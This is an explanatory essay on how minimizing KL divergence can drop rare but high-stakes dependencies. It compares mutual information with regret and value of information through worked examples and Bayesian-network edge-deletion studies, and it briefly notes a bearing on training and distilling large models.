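# Why minimizing KL divergence can discard weak but high-stakes dependencies

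## The basic ideas of divergence, dependence and decision

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every combination of values that its variables can take, and the number of combinations grows quickly as variables are added. Two yes-or-no variables need three numbers (the fourth probability follows, since all four add up to one), and twenty such variables need 1,048,575. If the twenty were independent, twenty numbers would be enough. So anyone storing, fitting or calculating with a large model has to choose which relationships between variables to leave out.

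A common rule is to pick the simpler model whose probabilities are closest to those of the original, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the measure to tell statistical populations apart, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures*. KL divergence averages over everything the model predicts and ignores how the predictions will be used. Dropping a relationship that improves prediction only slightly on average therefore adds little to the divergence, even when an important decision depends on that relationship.

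### A joint distribution and a dependency

Take someone who looks at the sky each morning before a long walk. The sky is dark or clear, and later it rains or stays dry. Suppose the long-run frequencies are these:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark sky | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Clear sky | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers form the joint distribution of sky and rain. The totals give each variable's own distribution, called its marginal. A conditional probability is a joint probability divided by a marginal one, so the probability of rain is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 given a dark sky and 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.3 given a clear sky. Knowing the sky changes the probability of rain, which makes their relationship a dependency. Learning that it rained also raises the probability that the morning was dark, from 0.5 to 0.75. A dependency need not be causal.

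A model without the link between sky and rain would give rain a probability of 0.6 every morning. It needs two numbers where the full table needs three.

### KL divergence as extra log loss

We can compare the two models by their log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.9 and it rains, the loss is 0.105. If it had given rain 0.1, the loss would have been 2.303, and if it had given rain zero, the loss would have been infinite. These losses are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

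Now let outcomes follow a distribution P while the predictions come from a distribution Q. The average log loss is then the cross-entropy of the two. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knows P cannot foresee each outcome; this unavoidable part is the entropy of P. KL divergence is what remains after subtracting it:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The result is never negative and is zero only if P and Q are the same (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a gambling interpretation. If a casino sets its odds by Q and a gambler knows the true probabilities P, then D(P||Q) is the highest average rate at which the gambler can grow the logarithm of a stake.

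There is a good reason to use the logarithm. A sensible score should give the best average result only to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Many scores do this, but Aboulalaâ points out that log loss is the only one, up to rescaling, that also depends only on the probability given to the event that occurred. This lets the loss on a long text split into a sum of losses on its successive words.

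The same splitting shows how frequency enters. For two variables X and Y,

D(P||Q) = D(P(X)||Q(X)) + Σ P(x) D(P(Y|x)||Q(Y|x))

where P(Y|x) stands for the distribution of Y given that X has the value x. Each error about Y counts in proportion to P(x), the frequency of the context in which it arises. Suppose dark skies came on one morning in a thousand. A bad rain forecast for dark mornings would then enter the total at a thousandth of its size, however bad it was for the walker.

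### Training and the two directions

Most statistical models, large language models among them, get their parameters by maximum likelihood: the fitting procedure looks for the parameters under which the observed data are most probable. That amounts to minimizing a KL divergence, and the proof takes two lines. Let there be N observations x₁, …, x_N, let F(x) be the fraction of them equal to x, and let Q be the model. Then

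D(F||Q) = Σ F(x) ln F(x) − Σ F(x) ln Q(x)

= (a term without Q) − (1/N) Σ ln Q(xᵢ)

The last sum is the log-likelihood of the data, so maximizing it minimizes the divergence. Training reduces the model's divergence from the data, but this does not guarantee that the model is close to the process that generated the data.

D(P||Q), with the original distribution P first, is the forward KL. The reverse KL, D(Q||P), averages over the outcomes that the simpler model Q produces. The two directions penalize different mistakes. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, compares them term by term. In the forward direction, the penalty for an outcome that really occurs grows without limit as the simpler model's probability for it falls to zero. In the reverse direction, an outcome to which the simpler model gives zero probability contributes nothing, however common it is in reality. Reverse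 KL becomes infinite when the simpler model gives probability to an outcome that never occurs.

A model too small to fit all the data must make errors, and the direction of KL it minimizes affects which kind. When the data have several separate peaks, minimizing forward KL gives a broad distribution that spreads across them, and minimizing reverse KL gives a narrow one around a few, as *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) describes. Pretraining on text minimizes forward KL, while a common objective for adjusting a language model to human feedback penalizes reverse KL from the model before the adjustment.

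Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, gives an example with two binary variables that always agree. Both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The simpler model has to treat them as independent. Minimizing forward KL gives each variable its correct marginal, so "both 0" gets probability 1/16, "both 1" gets 9/16, and each of the two impossible combinations gets 3/16. Minimizing reverse KL keeps only "both 1" and drops the other case. Each solution has infinite divergence under the other measure. Minka concludes that neither measure is better in itself, since the choice depends on which properties of the original distribution one wants to preserve.

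Forward KL never lets a real outcome fall to probability zero, but keeping a rare outcome possible is much weaker than preserving the relationship that would have predicted it. This property alone is not enough to favour forward KL wherever rare events matter. In Minka's example, the forward solution also loses the important fact that the variables agree, and puts 3/8 of its probability on combinations that cannot occur.

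### Mutual information

The cost of treating two variables as independent has a name of its own. Mutual information is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the product of their marginals:

I(X;Y) = D( P(X,Y) || P(X)P(Y) )

It is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise. For the walker, the product of the marginals gives 0.30 to each of the two cells with rain and 0.20 to each of the two without. Putting these beside the true table gives

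0.45 ln(0.45/0.30) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.30) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.20) ≈ 0.205 nats.

Someone who ignores the sky when predicting rain has an average log loss of 0.673, and someone who uses it has 0.468. The difference is the same 0.205.

No other model without the link does better. If Q treats X and Y as independent but has marginals of its own, then

D(P||Q) = I(X;Y) + D(P(X)||Q(X)) + D(P(Y)||Q(Y))

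and the last two terms vanish only when Q's marginals are the true ones. Mutual information is thus the smallest forward KL at which one can remove the dependency, and it makes no difference to the figure whether the walker minds getting wet.

### Expected utility, stakes and regret

Decision theory brings that in. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act:

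EU(A) = Σ P(o|A) U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without it has 10. If the probability of rain is 0.6, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

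Add the sky from the table above. On a dark morning leaving the umbrella is worth only 1, and the walker takes it. On a clear morning leaving it is worth 7, and the walker leaves it. Half the mornings are of each kind, so this policy earns 6 on average. The model without the link recommends the umbrella every day and earns 5. The gap of 1 is the regret, the expected utility lost by acting on the simplified model instead of the original:

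regret = EU of the best act according to P − EU of the best act according to Q

with both expectations taken under P. (Here the regret equals the value of information of the sky, the gain in expected utility from observing it before choosing.) The stakes of a decision are the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes, in this case 10.

Utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by a thousand changes no choice but multiplies both the stakes and the regret by a thousand, so the stakes of two decisions can be compared only if their utilities are on a common scale. The spacing of the utilities matters as well as their order. In a second version of the case, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, which ranks the outcomes as before. When the probability of rain is 0.6, it is now better to leave the umbrella, with an expected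 utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it. Dropping the link between sky and rain now has a regret of 0.7. The mutual information is 0.205 nats in both versions.

KL divergence is itself a kind of regret. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define regret for any loss function as the extra expected loss from taking the act that would be best under Q when outcomes follow P. When the act is to announce a probability distribution and the loss is log loss, this regret equals D(P||Q). They name coding and a form of proportional betting as problems where log loss is clearly the right one to use, but most decisions are of other kinds.

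In the umbrella example, any departure from P increases expected log loss, but it reduces the walker's expected utility only if it changes a choice. A model that put the probability of rain at 0.8 on dark mornings and 0.4 on clear ones would diverge from P by about 0.029 nats, yet with the first set of utilities it would give the right advice every day.

### When simplification loses anything

This problem arises only when the simpler model cannot match the truth. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024), a paper on statistical inference, states that the smallest divergence from the truth to a family of models is zero if the family contains the truth and positive otherwise. When it is zero, the minimizer is the truth itself, so every dependency survives, rare or common, and the regret is zero for every decision, whatever the stakes.

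Minimizing KL divergence loses a dependency only when some constraint keeps the fitted model from matching the true distribution. A limit on the number of parameters, the links between variables or the bits that store each number can exclude the true distribution from the model family. When data or training time is limited, the family may contain the true distribution, but the fit still misses it because the sample lacks some relationship or the optimization stops early. Large language models face both kinds of limit. Aboulalaâ treats the true distribution of text as lying outside what such a model can express, and adds that training is not guaranteed to find even the best member of the family.

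Statisticians call the member of the family with the smallest divergence the pseudo-true value. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as "the actual target of the fitting procedure under misspecification", and warns that this can be dangerous if the investigator wanted to know something else. More data will not help, because it only brings the fit closer to that target. Minka observes that all the divergences give similar results when the simple family fits the truth well, but that when it fits less well, the choice among them depends on what the approximation is for.

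This question matters in practice for AI safety because developers train large models on average log loss. They often use similar averages to compress or distil them (train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's output probabilities), always within some limit on size, data or computing time. Whether the resulting system acts safely can depend on a situation that makes up a tiny share of the average. Aboulalaâ also writes of the language model that "no term in its objective refers to the world".

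## How information and decisions rank the same dependency differently

Decision theory has its own measure of how much a dependency matters, the value of information. This is the gain in expected utility from observing a variable X before choosing an action a:

VoI(X) = Σ P(x) max_a EU(a|x) − max_a EU(a)

In the first term, the decision maker sees X and picks the best action for each of its values, while in the second they must pick one action for all of them. The difference is never negative, since the decision maker can always ignore X. Ronald Howard developed the measure in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of the idea back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s.

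Mutual information has nearly the same form. For any loss function, Xu compares two people who both see X and choose an action whose loss depends on Y. One treats Y as independent of X, and the other uses the true relationship. The value of the dependency is the difference between their expected losses. If the action is to announce a probability distribution for Y and the loss is log loss, this difference is the mutual information. If the losses are the cost of an accident and the cost of preventing it, the difference is measured in those costs. The two measures differ only in the loss function, but changing it can reverse which of two dependencies ranks higher.

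### A warning light that is seldom on

Suppose an operator decides every hour whether to keep a plant running. A warning light is on with probability 0.001. The chance of a disaster that hour is 0.02 when the light is on and zero when it is off. A disaster costs 1,000,000. Shutting down for the hour costs 1,000 and prevents any disaster.

A model without the link between light and disaster gives disaster the same probability every hour, 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. Running the plant then has an expected cost of 20, below the 1,000 for a shutdown, so the operator always runs it. With the link, running the plant while the light is on has an expected cost of 20,000, so the operator shuts it down. When the light is off, there is no risk and the operator keeps the plant running. The expected cost falls to 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so using the link saves 19 per decision.

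Its mutual information is

0.001 × [0.02 ln(0.02/0.00002) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99998)] + 0.999 × ln(1/0.99998) ≈ 0.00014 nats.

The term in square brackets is fairly large, at 0.118 nats, but it is multiplied by the frequency of the light, 0.001, so the total is tiny.

Now suppose two fair binary variables agree 90% of the time. Someone sees one and guesses the other, losing one unit if wrong. Using the dependency lowers their error rate from 50% to 10%.

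| Link | Mutual information | Expected saving per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light and disaster | 0.00014 nats | 19 |
| Two fair variables | 0.37 nats | 0.4 |

If a model of all four variables can include only one link, the smallest divergence for each choice is the mutual information of the omitted link, because the two pairs are independent of each other. Minimizing KL keeps the link between the fair variables, which gives a divergence of 0.00014 nats and a regret of 19. Keeping the warning light's link instead gives a divergence of 0.37 nats and a regret of 0.4. This comparison assumes that losses are on a common scale and that the two decisions come up equally often. The KL choice would have lower total regret only if the guess came up more than about 48 times as often as the decision at the plant.

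Seeing the light removes about 59% of the uncertainty about disasters, while seeing one fair variable removes slightly less of the uncertainty about the other, 53%. But disasters are so rare that the entropy of the disaster variable is only 0.00024 nats. KL divergence measures the loss in nats rather than as a share of the entropy, so ignoring the light's link to disasters adds very little to it.

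Changing the cost of the disaster changes the value of the link but leaves the mutual information at 0.00014 nats. If a disaster cost less than 50,000, the operator would keep running even with the light on, so the link would be worth nothing. Above that figure, the link's value rises steadily until the disaster costs 50 million, when the best policy for an operator without the link becomes shutting down every hour. From that point on, the link saves 999 per decision.

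### A small shift in a common risk

A dependency that applies all the time can also look negligible. Suppose the risk of disaster is either 1.0% or 1.2%, with equal probability, and a signal shows which. The disaster again costs 1,000,000, and a precaution that removes the risk entirely costs 11,500.

Without the signal, the risk is 1.1%, so skipping the precaution has an expected cost of 11,000, less than the precaution's price of 11,500. With the signal, the decision maker skips the precaution when the risk is 1.0%, at an expected cost of 10,000, and buys it when the risk is 1.2%, because skipping it would then have an expected cost of 12,000. The average cost falls to 10,750, a saving of 250. The link carries about 0.000046 nats, some 8,000 times less than the one between the two fair variables, but is worth 625 times as much. Measuring information as a share of entropy would still rank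 the link low, because the signal removes less than 0.1% of the entropy.

The reason lies in how each measure responds to a small shift. Let the risk be p + δ or p − δ with equal probability, while a model without the link uses p. The divergence in the first case is

D = (p + δ) ln(1 + δ/p) + (1 − p − δ) ln(1 − δ/(1 − p))

For small u, ln(1 + u) is close to u − u²/2. Substituting this and dropping cubes and higher powers turns the first product into δ + δ²/2p and the second into −δ + δ²/2(1 − p). The terms in δ cancel, because whatever probability disaster gains, safety loses. This leaves

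D ≈ δ² / 2p(1 − p)

and the case p − δ gives the same. With p = 0.011 and δ = 0.001 the formula returns the 0.000046 nats.

The saving does not shrink like this. Let L be the cost of the disaster and t the risk at which the precaution just pays for itself, here 11,500/1,000,000 = 0.0115. The signal changes the decision only if it carries the risk across t, and its value is then

VoI = (L/2) × (δ − |t − p|)

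which is 250 in the example. If the precaution cost 11,000, the starting risk would sit exactly on the threshold and the value would be Lδ/2. Under those conditions the two measures part company quickly:

| Shift δ | Mutual information | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000046 nats | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000046 nats | 50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000000046 nats | 5 |

Making the shift ten times smaller divides the value by ten and the information by a hundred, so the value per nat rises tenfold. It has no upper limit, even when the stakes are fixed.

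The value of a small piece of news depends heavily on the starting belief. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, work through a similar case, in which someone decides whether to insure and for how much, and then learns that the risk is slightly higher or lower than they thought. If the person is well below the threshold for buying insurance, a small enough piece of news has a value of exactly zero. At the threshold, its value is proportional to the shift in belief. Above the threshold, where the person is already insured and only adjusts the amount, the value is proportional to the square of the shift, because the old amount was nearly right. In that last case, KL divergence and regret shrink at the same rate, and they differ only because regret also scales with the stakes. KL divergence shrinks with the square of the shift while regret shrinks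 in proportion to it only when the choice is between distinct options, such as shutting down or not, and the starting belief is close to the point of indifference.

The same analysis also shows that a dependency can carry plenty of information and have no value. In De Lara and Gossner's two-state example, a safe action pays 2 in both states. One riskier action pays 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, and another pays 2.5 in the second and nothing in the first. The safe action is best whenever the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. A signal that moves this probability from 0.5 to either 0.35 or 0.65 carries 0.046 nats, a thousand times as much as the signal about the 1.0% and 1.2% risks. But this signal is worth nothing, because the person chooses the safe action either way.

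### The decision maker for whom KL divergence is right

KL divergence is still the exact regret of a particular kind of decision maker. The proportional betting that Grünwald and Dawid name as a good fit for log loss is called Kelly gambling, and the arithmetic is short. A Kelly gambler divides all her money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities Q(x) she gives them. If a winning bet pays o(x) times the stake, she ends the round with Q(x)o(x) times what she had. The logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

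Σ P(x) ln Q(x) + Σ P(x) ln o(x)

The second sum does not depend on the gambler's beliefs, so a rival who knows P gains D(P||Q) more per round, whatever the odds. If utility is the logarithm of money, this difference is the first gambler's regret.

For the bettor, the ranking by nats is correct. Suppose she bets on disasters at the plant without looking at the warning light, against a rival who looks. A disaster comes about once in 50,000 rounds and multiplies the rival's wealth relative to hers by 1,000, while between disasters their relative wealth barely changes. Over a very long run, her wealth relative to the rival's halves every 5,000 rounds on average. If she ignores one of the fair variables when betting on the other, it halves about every two rounds. But she chooses how much of her money to bet on a disaster, and without the light she would stake only 0.00002 of it. The plant operator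 has no such choice, because the disaster costs 1,000,000 whatever probability the model assigns to it.

Log loss can also be interpreted in terms of yes-or-no decisions because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. In 1989 Mark Schervish showed that any proper scoring rule is equivalent to the expected utility of a portfolio of future yes-or-no decisions, when the forecaster does not yet know which of them she will face (*Learning Against Nature*, 2026). The decisions have different thresholds, and each scoring rule weights those thresholds differently.

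Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the weights for log loss. They describe a decision by its threshold c: a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Suppose the true probability is p and a model gives q. The model leads to the wrong action only if c lies between the two, and the regret is then |p − c|. In their formula, log loss adds up the costs over all thresholds with weight 1/c(1 − c). Subtracting the part that even a forecaster with the true probability must pay leaves

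D(P||Q) = ∫ |p − c| / c(1 − c) dc

with the integral running over the thresholds between q and p.

When q misses p by a small δ, the affected thresholds form a band of width δ, and the average regret inside the band is δ/2. Multiplying these produces the square, and applying the weight gives δ²/(2p(1 − p)) again. A person making one particular decision has one threshold and may lose the full δ.

The weights also favour log loss. The weight is 88 at a threshold of 0.0115, the one in the full-precaution example, but only 4 at even odds. The Brier score, the average squared error, weights every threshold equally, so Flores and colleagues suggest log loss where one kind of error costs far more than the other. KL divergence can therefore be sensitive to rare, expensive outcomes, but it has two narrower faults. It averages over decisions that the user may never face, and it scales the two costs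 in each decision to add up to 1, so a disaster costing 1,000,000 counts the same as one costing 10 if the precaution costs the same fraction of the loss in both cases.

The first of these faults has come up in medicine, where Flores and colleagues discuss a 2017 objection by Assel and colleagues that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider plausible. A calculation with numbers from *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) illustrates the same problem for log loss. The paper combines the reports 0.3 and 0.8 by several formulas. Averaging gives 0.55, and the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events occurs gives 0.86. If 0.86 is right, using 0.55 adds 0.22 nats to the expected log loss, but someone who acts whenever the probability exceeds one half would act in either case.

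Grünwald and Dawid show that almost any decision problem yields its own proper scoring rule, which scores each forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. In the plant operator's problem, the divergence associated with this rule is the regret of 19. Methods that build the utility into the objective start from this idea.

### When one signal is better for every decision

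Some signals are at least as useful as others whatever the utilities are. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) restates Blackwell's theorem: signal A is at least as good as signal B for every decision about a state S exactly when B is a garbling of A. This means that someone could produce B from A by adding noise, without looking at S again. If B is a garbling of A, whoever has A can add the noise themselves and then do whatever the owner of B would have done. The converse, that A is at least as good for every decision only if B is a garbling of A, is much harder to prove.

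If B is a garbling of A, then A also carries at least as much mutual information about S, so information and decisions agree. The reverse fails, and Rauh and colleagues have a small example. There are three states and two binary signals, X₁ and X₂:

| State | X₁ | X₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

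The decision maker earns one unit for choosing the first action in state 1 or the second action in state 2, and nothing otherwise. X₂ carries 0.45 nats of information about the state, more than twice the 0.22 nats carried by X₁. Yet someone who sees X₁ earns 1/2 on average, compared with 3/8 for someone who sees X₂. Always taking the first action without any signal also earns 3/8 on average, so X₂ does not increase the expected payoff here. X₂ is good at identifying state 0, but no action earns anything in that state.

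Even if one signal carries more mutual information than another for every possible distribution of the state, it can still be worse for some decision. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) uses the example from Rauh and colleagues against another ordering, Claude Shannon's, and then looks for the narrower class of decision makers for whom that ordering does hold.

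Deleting a link replaces a signal with pure noise, which is the most extreme form of garbling, so an optimal decision maker never gains by it. Choosing between two links is different, because neither the warning light nor one of the fair variables can be produced by adding noise to the other. By Blackwell's theorem, each is therefore the better signal for some decision, and any fixed ranking of the two, in nats or another unit, will be wrong for some decision maker.

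When X and Y are independent, their mutual information is zero, and so is the value of seeing X in any decision whose payoff depends only on the action and Y. Seeing X doesn't change the probabilities of Y, so the action that was best before is still best. When the mutual information is small but positive, seeing X may have value, and how much regret can result from ignoring it depends on the stakes.

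The condition on the payoff matters because some payoffs also depend on X. Xu describes a driver considering a lane change next to a truck. The truck brakes one time in ten. A car hidden behind it cuts in 60% of the time when the truck brakes and 10% of the time otherwise, or 15% overall. Changing lanes gains 1 if the truck brakes and no car cuts in, and loses 1 in every other case. A driver with the right model never changes lanes, so watching the truck has no value for them. A driver who watches the truck but whose model omits the link between braking and cutting in thinks the chance of a car cutting in is 15%. This driver changes lanes whenever the truck brakes and loses 0.02 on average, which is worse than not watching the truck. So when payoffs depend on the signal, a modeller deciding which links to keep should look at the regret from dropping each one, which can be positive even where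 the value of information is zero.

### A meteorite and the price of a zero

In the warning light and small shift in risk examples, KL divergence gave too little weight to a link that mattered. It can also give far too much weight to a rare event. In *Epistemic vs. Instrumental Rationality*, a LessWrong post, Peter de Blanc (2009) supposes that a meteorite has a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of striking his apartment tomorrow, and asks whether 0 or 1/2 is the better approximation. The better approximation by KL divergence is 1/2, with a divergence of about one bit (0.69 nats). Zero has infinite divergence because it rules out a possible event. In practice de Blanc would use 0. A meteorite can do only a finite amount of harm, while someone who believed in a 50% chance of a strike would have to start moving their belongings out.

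One commenter compared 0 and 1/2 as approximations of the true probability p of a strike, where a shield costs S and a strike costs M. Buying the shield is right if pM is greater than S. Someone who uses 0 never buys it, and loses pM − S when they should have. Someone who uses 1/2 buys it whenever M is more than 2S, and loses S − pM when they should not have. So 1/2 is the better approximation only when M exceeds S/p. If p is 10⁻¹⁸ and the shield costs 1,000, the damage would have to exceed 10²¹.

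In the threshold formula, using 0 leads to a mistake only in decisions whose threshold is below 10⁻¹⁸, where the precaution costs less than a quintillionth of the harm it prevents. Using 1/2 leads to a mistake at every threshold from there up to one half, including nearly every precaution anyone has considered against a meteorite. But the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) grows so fast near zero that the total for the first, tiny group of decisions is infinite. This makes sense for the Kelly gambler, because she loses all her money if she bets nothing on an outcome that then occurs.

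Another commenter wrote that KL divergence embodies "a particular, implicit utility function", and that this is often the wrong one. Someone else identified it as the utility function of a person who wants to keep messages short. A code built on 1/2 uses one bit to report whether the meteorite struck, while a code built on 0 has no finite message for a strike. A different divergence would embody a different utility function. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, favours 0 here, but the commenter who suggested it added that one could construct other cases where it too gives impractical results.

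Several commenters also objected to limiting the choice to 0 and 1/2. The conflict goes away if any value is allowed. For example, an approximation of 10⁻¹² has a divergence of about 10⁻¹² nats, and nobody relying on it would buy a shield at an ordinary price.

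## Deleting weak links from a graph

Choosing which links to keep is a practical problem in Bayesian networks, which store a joint distribution as a graph. Each node is a variable, and arrows run to it from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability of a complete outcome.

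*Reduction of Computational Complexity in Bayesian Networks through Removal of Weak Dependences* (Kjærulff, 1994) gives a small medical example. Coughing, bronchitis and lung cancer can each cause breathlessness, and bronchitis also causes coughing. If every variable has five possible values, the tables for coughing and breathlessness need 520 numbers. They need only 220 if we assume that the probability of lung cancer doesn't depend on coughing once bronchitis and breathlessness are known.

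Real networks can have hundreds of variables, so exact calculation may need more memory than a computer has. Their builders and users therefore look for links they can delete without changing the network's probability distribution much, and they often measure the change by KL divergence.

### The best tree

In 1968 Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, solved the problem for a very simple kind of network, in which each variable has at most one parent, so that the links form a tree. Ten variables can form 100 million different trees, so trying them all is impractical. But the divergence of a tree T from the true distribution P has a convenient form:

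D(P||T) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ I(Xᵢ; parent of Xᵢ)

Here H is entropy. The first two terms are the same for every tree, so the best tree is the one whose links have the largest total mutual information. The procedure for finding it is short:

1. Compute the mutual information of every pair of variables.
2. Sort the pairs from the largest value to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and add each link, unless it would close a loop.
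4. Stop when the links connect all the variables.

Chow and Liu work through an example with four binary variables. The mutual information is 0.189 nats between the second and third variables, 0.079 between the first and second, 0.0051 between the fourth and each of the others, and 0.00005 between the first and third. The procedure takes the two strongest links and then any one of the three links to the fourth variable. The resulting tree has a KL divergence of 0.094 nats, compared with 0.364 for a model with no links.

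They also tested the method on about 19,000 numerals that four inventory clerks had written by hand in a department store. A scanner turned each numeral into 96 yes-or-no measurements, and each digit had its own tree. The error rate was 0.42% when they chose links by mutual information, compared with 0.90% when they treated the measurements as independent and 0.83% when they linked each measurement to the one before it. But Chow and Liu pointed out that their criterion does not minimize the recognition error rate. A link can score well by predicting measurements that don't help tell one digit from another.

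*Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which traders use Chow-Liu trees to estimate an asset's value from its price and a private signal. With three normally distributed variables, the Chow-Liu tree drops the link between the two that correlate least. If those are the signal and the value, the tree connects them only through the price, and a trader who can see the price ignores the signal. The signal is lost because the tree minimizes the divergence of all the variables together, while the trader needs to predict only the value. The market could not clear if every trader ignored their signal, so in equilibrium some traders use other trees, and the price stays less informative than if they all used the full distribution. As random changes in supply shrink, the price comes to reveal almost all the traders'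 private information if they use the full distribution, but not if they use Chow-Liu trees.

### Spending a budget of divergence

Kjærulff starts from a finished network and deletes links one at a time. Programs for exact calculation group the variables into overlapping clusters and store a table for each cluster. The size of a table multiplies with every variable in it, so a few large clusters usually take up most of the memory. Deleting the link between two variables X and Y allows their cluster to split into smaller ones. The cost is their conditional mutual information, given the other variables Z in the cluster:

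I(X;Y|Z) = Σ P(z) I(X;Y|Z=z)

This is how much X improves the prediction of Y, on average, for someone who already knows Z. The factor P(z) again gives a low score to a link that matters only in a rare context.

The divergences from successive deletions add up, so a user can set a limit on the total and delete the weakest links until the total reaches it. Kjærulff set the limit at 0.001 and tested the method on four networks. One was Pathfinder, which is used to diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Two were parts of the MUNIN system, which is used to diagnose disorders of the peripheral nerves, and the fourth models the biological processes in a water treatment plant.

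| Network | Links deleted | Table entries before | Table entries after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 26 | 187,000 | 119,000 |
| MUNIN1 | 145 | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| MUNIN2 | 190 | 184 million | 7.3 million |
| Water treatment | 126 | 9.4 million | 260,000 |

The saving on MUNIN2 made exact calculation possible. Part of the saving on the last two networks came from fixing some parentless variables at their "normal" state.

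A limit of 0.001 leaves room to delete about seven links as informative as the one between the warning light and the disaster. In Pathfinder, deleting 26 links added less than 0.00004 nats per link on average, slightly less than the information in the signal that separated a risk of 1.0% from one of 1.2%. A link that weak may decide a diagnosis or be irrelevant to all of them, and its score is the same in both cases. Kjærulff calculates that no probability can change by more than about 0.02 under this limit. This bound is useful for a probability of 0.4 but not for one of 0.00002, and Kjærulff adds that it is only a rough guide once the user enters evidence about a particular case. The experiments measured the savings in memory and did not compare any diagnoses.

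In 1997 Robert van Engelen proposed deleting arrows from the network itself, before a program forms the clusters. Choi, Chan and Darwiche (2005), in *On Bayesian Network Approximation by Edge Deletion*, explain that the KL divergence from deleting an arrow is again a conditional mutual information, and that the divergences for several arrows can be summed as long as no variable loses more than one incoming arrow. They also warn that the approximation may be poor when unlikely evidence is observed.

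### When evidence arrives

Evidence is what the user observes about a case, such as a symptom or an alarm. The divergence that Kjærulff and van Engelen calculate averages over all possible evidence, so it can be small even if one unlikely observation leads to a very large error.

The following example has the same structure as one in the appendix to Choi and colleagues' paper. Suppose two gauges always agree, and both read high one hour in a thousand. An alarm always sounds if the gauges disagree, and otherwise sounds by mistake four times in a million hours. Since the gauges never disagree, every alarm is a mistake. The link between the gauges carries only 0.008 nats because both nearly always read normal.

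A model without this link treats the gauges as independent, so it predicts that they will disagree in about 0.2% of hours. When the alarm sounds, the model puts the probability that they disagree at 99.8%, although they cannot disagree. An operator who relied on it would look for a faulty gauge after every alarm. Given an alarm, the model's divergence from the truth is 6.2 nats, nearly 800 times what it was before the alarm.

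Choi and colleagues propose choosing the new probabilities after the evidence has arrived. If the evidence fixes the value of a parent Y, the arrow from Y to its child X is no longer needed. One can put that value into X's table and lose nothing. If the evidence almost fixes Y, one can average over the entries in X's table, weighting them by the probabilities of Y given the evidence e. They prove that the divergence after the evidence is then at most

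ln( Q(e) / P(e) ) + H(Y|e)

where P is the original network and Q the simplified one. The second term is small when the evidence leaves little doubt about Y. The first compares the probabilities that the two networks gave to the evidence in advance, and it has no upper limit. In the gauge example it accounts for almost all of the 6.2 nats.

In tests on six networks, this method matched or beat belief propagation, a standard approximate method, while using much smaller tables than exact calculation. On a third MUNIN network, the largest table shrank to 1.3% of its original size, and the most likely value changed for 1.7% of the variables. These tests could easily have missed a failure like the one with the gauges. Choi and colleagues sampled evidence that a user would probably encounter, so unlikely combinations rarely came up. Their count of changed values also would not include a risk that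 fell from 2% to almost nothing, because "no disaster" is the most likely value both before and after the links are deleted.

### What average accuracy can detect

Ratnapinda and Druzdzel tested how many links can be removed from a classifier before its accuracy suffers in *An Empirical Evaluation of Costs and Benefits of Simplifying Bayesian Networks* (2014). They built networks from six public data sets, including chess endgames, mushrooms and handwritten digits, and removed the links from weakest to strongest. They measured a link's strength by how much the child's probabilities differ between the parent's values, using four distance measures instead of mutual information. Removing about 20% of the links barely changed the accuracy and cut the memory needed by almost a factor of ten. Accuracy fell sharply as they removed more, then levelled off once 60 to 80% of the links were gone.

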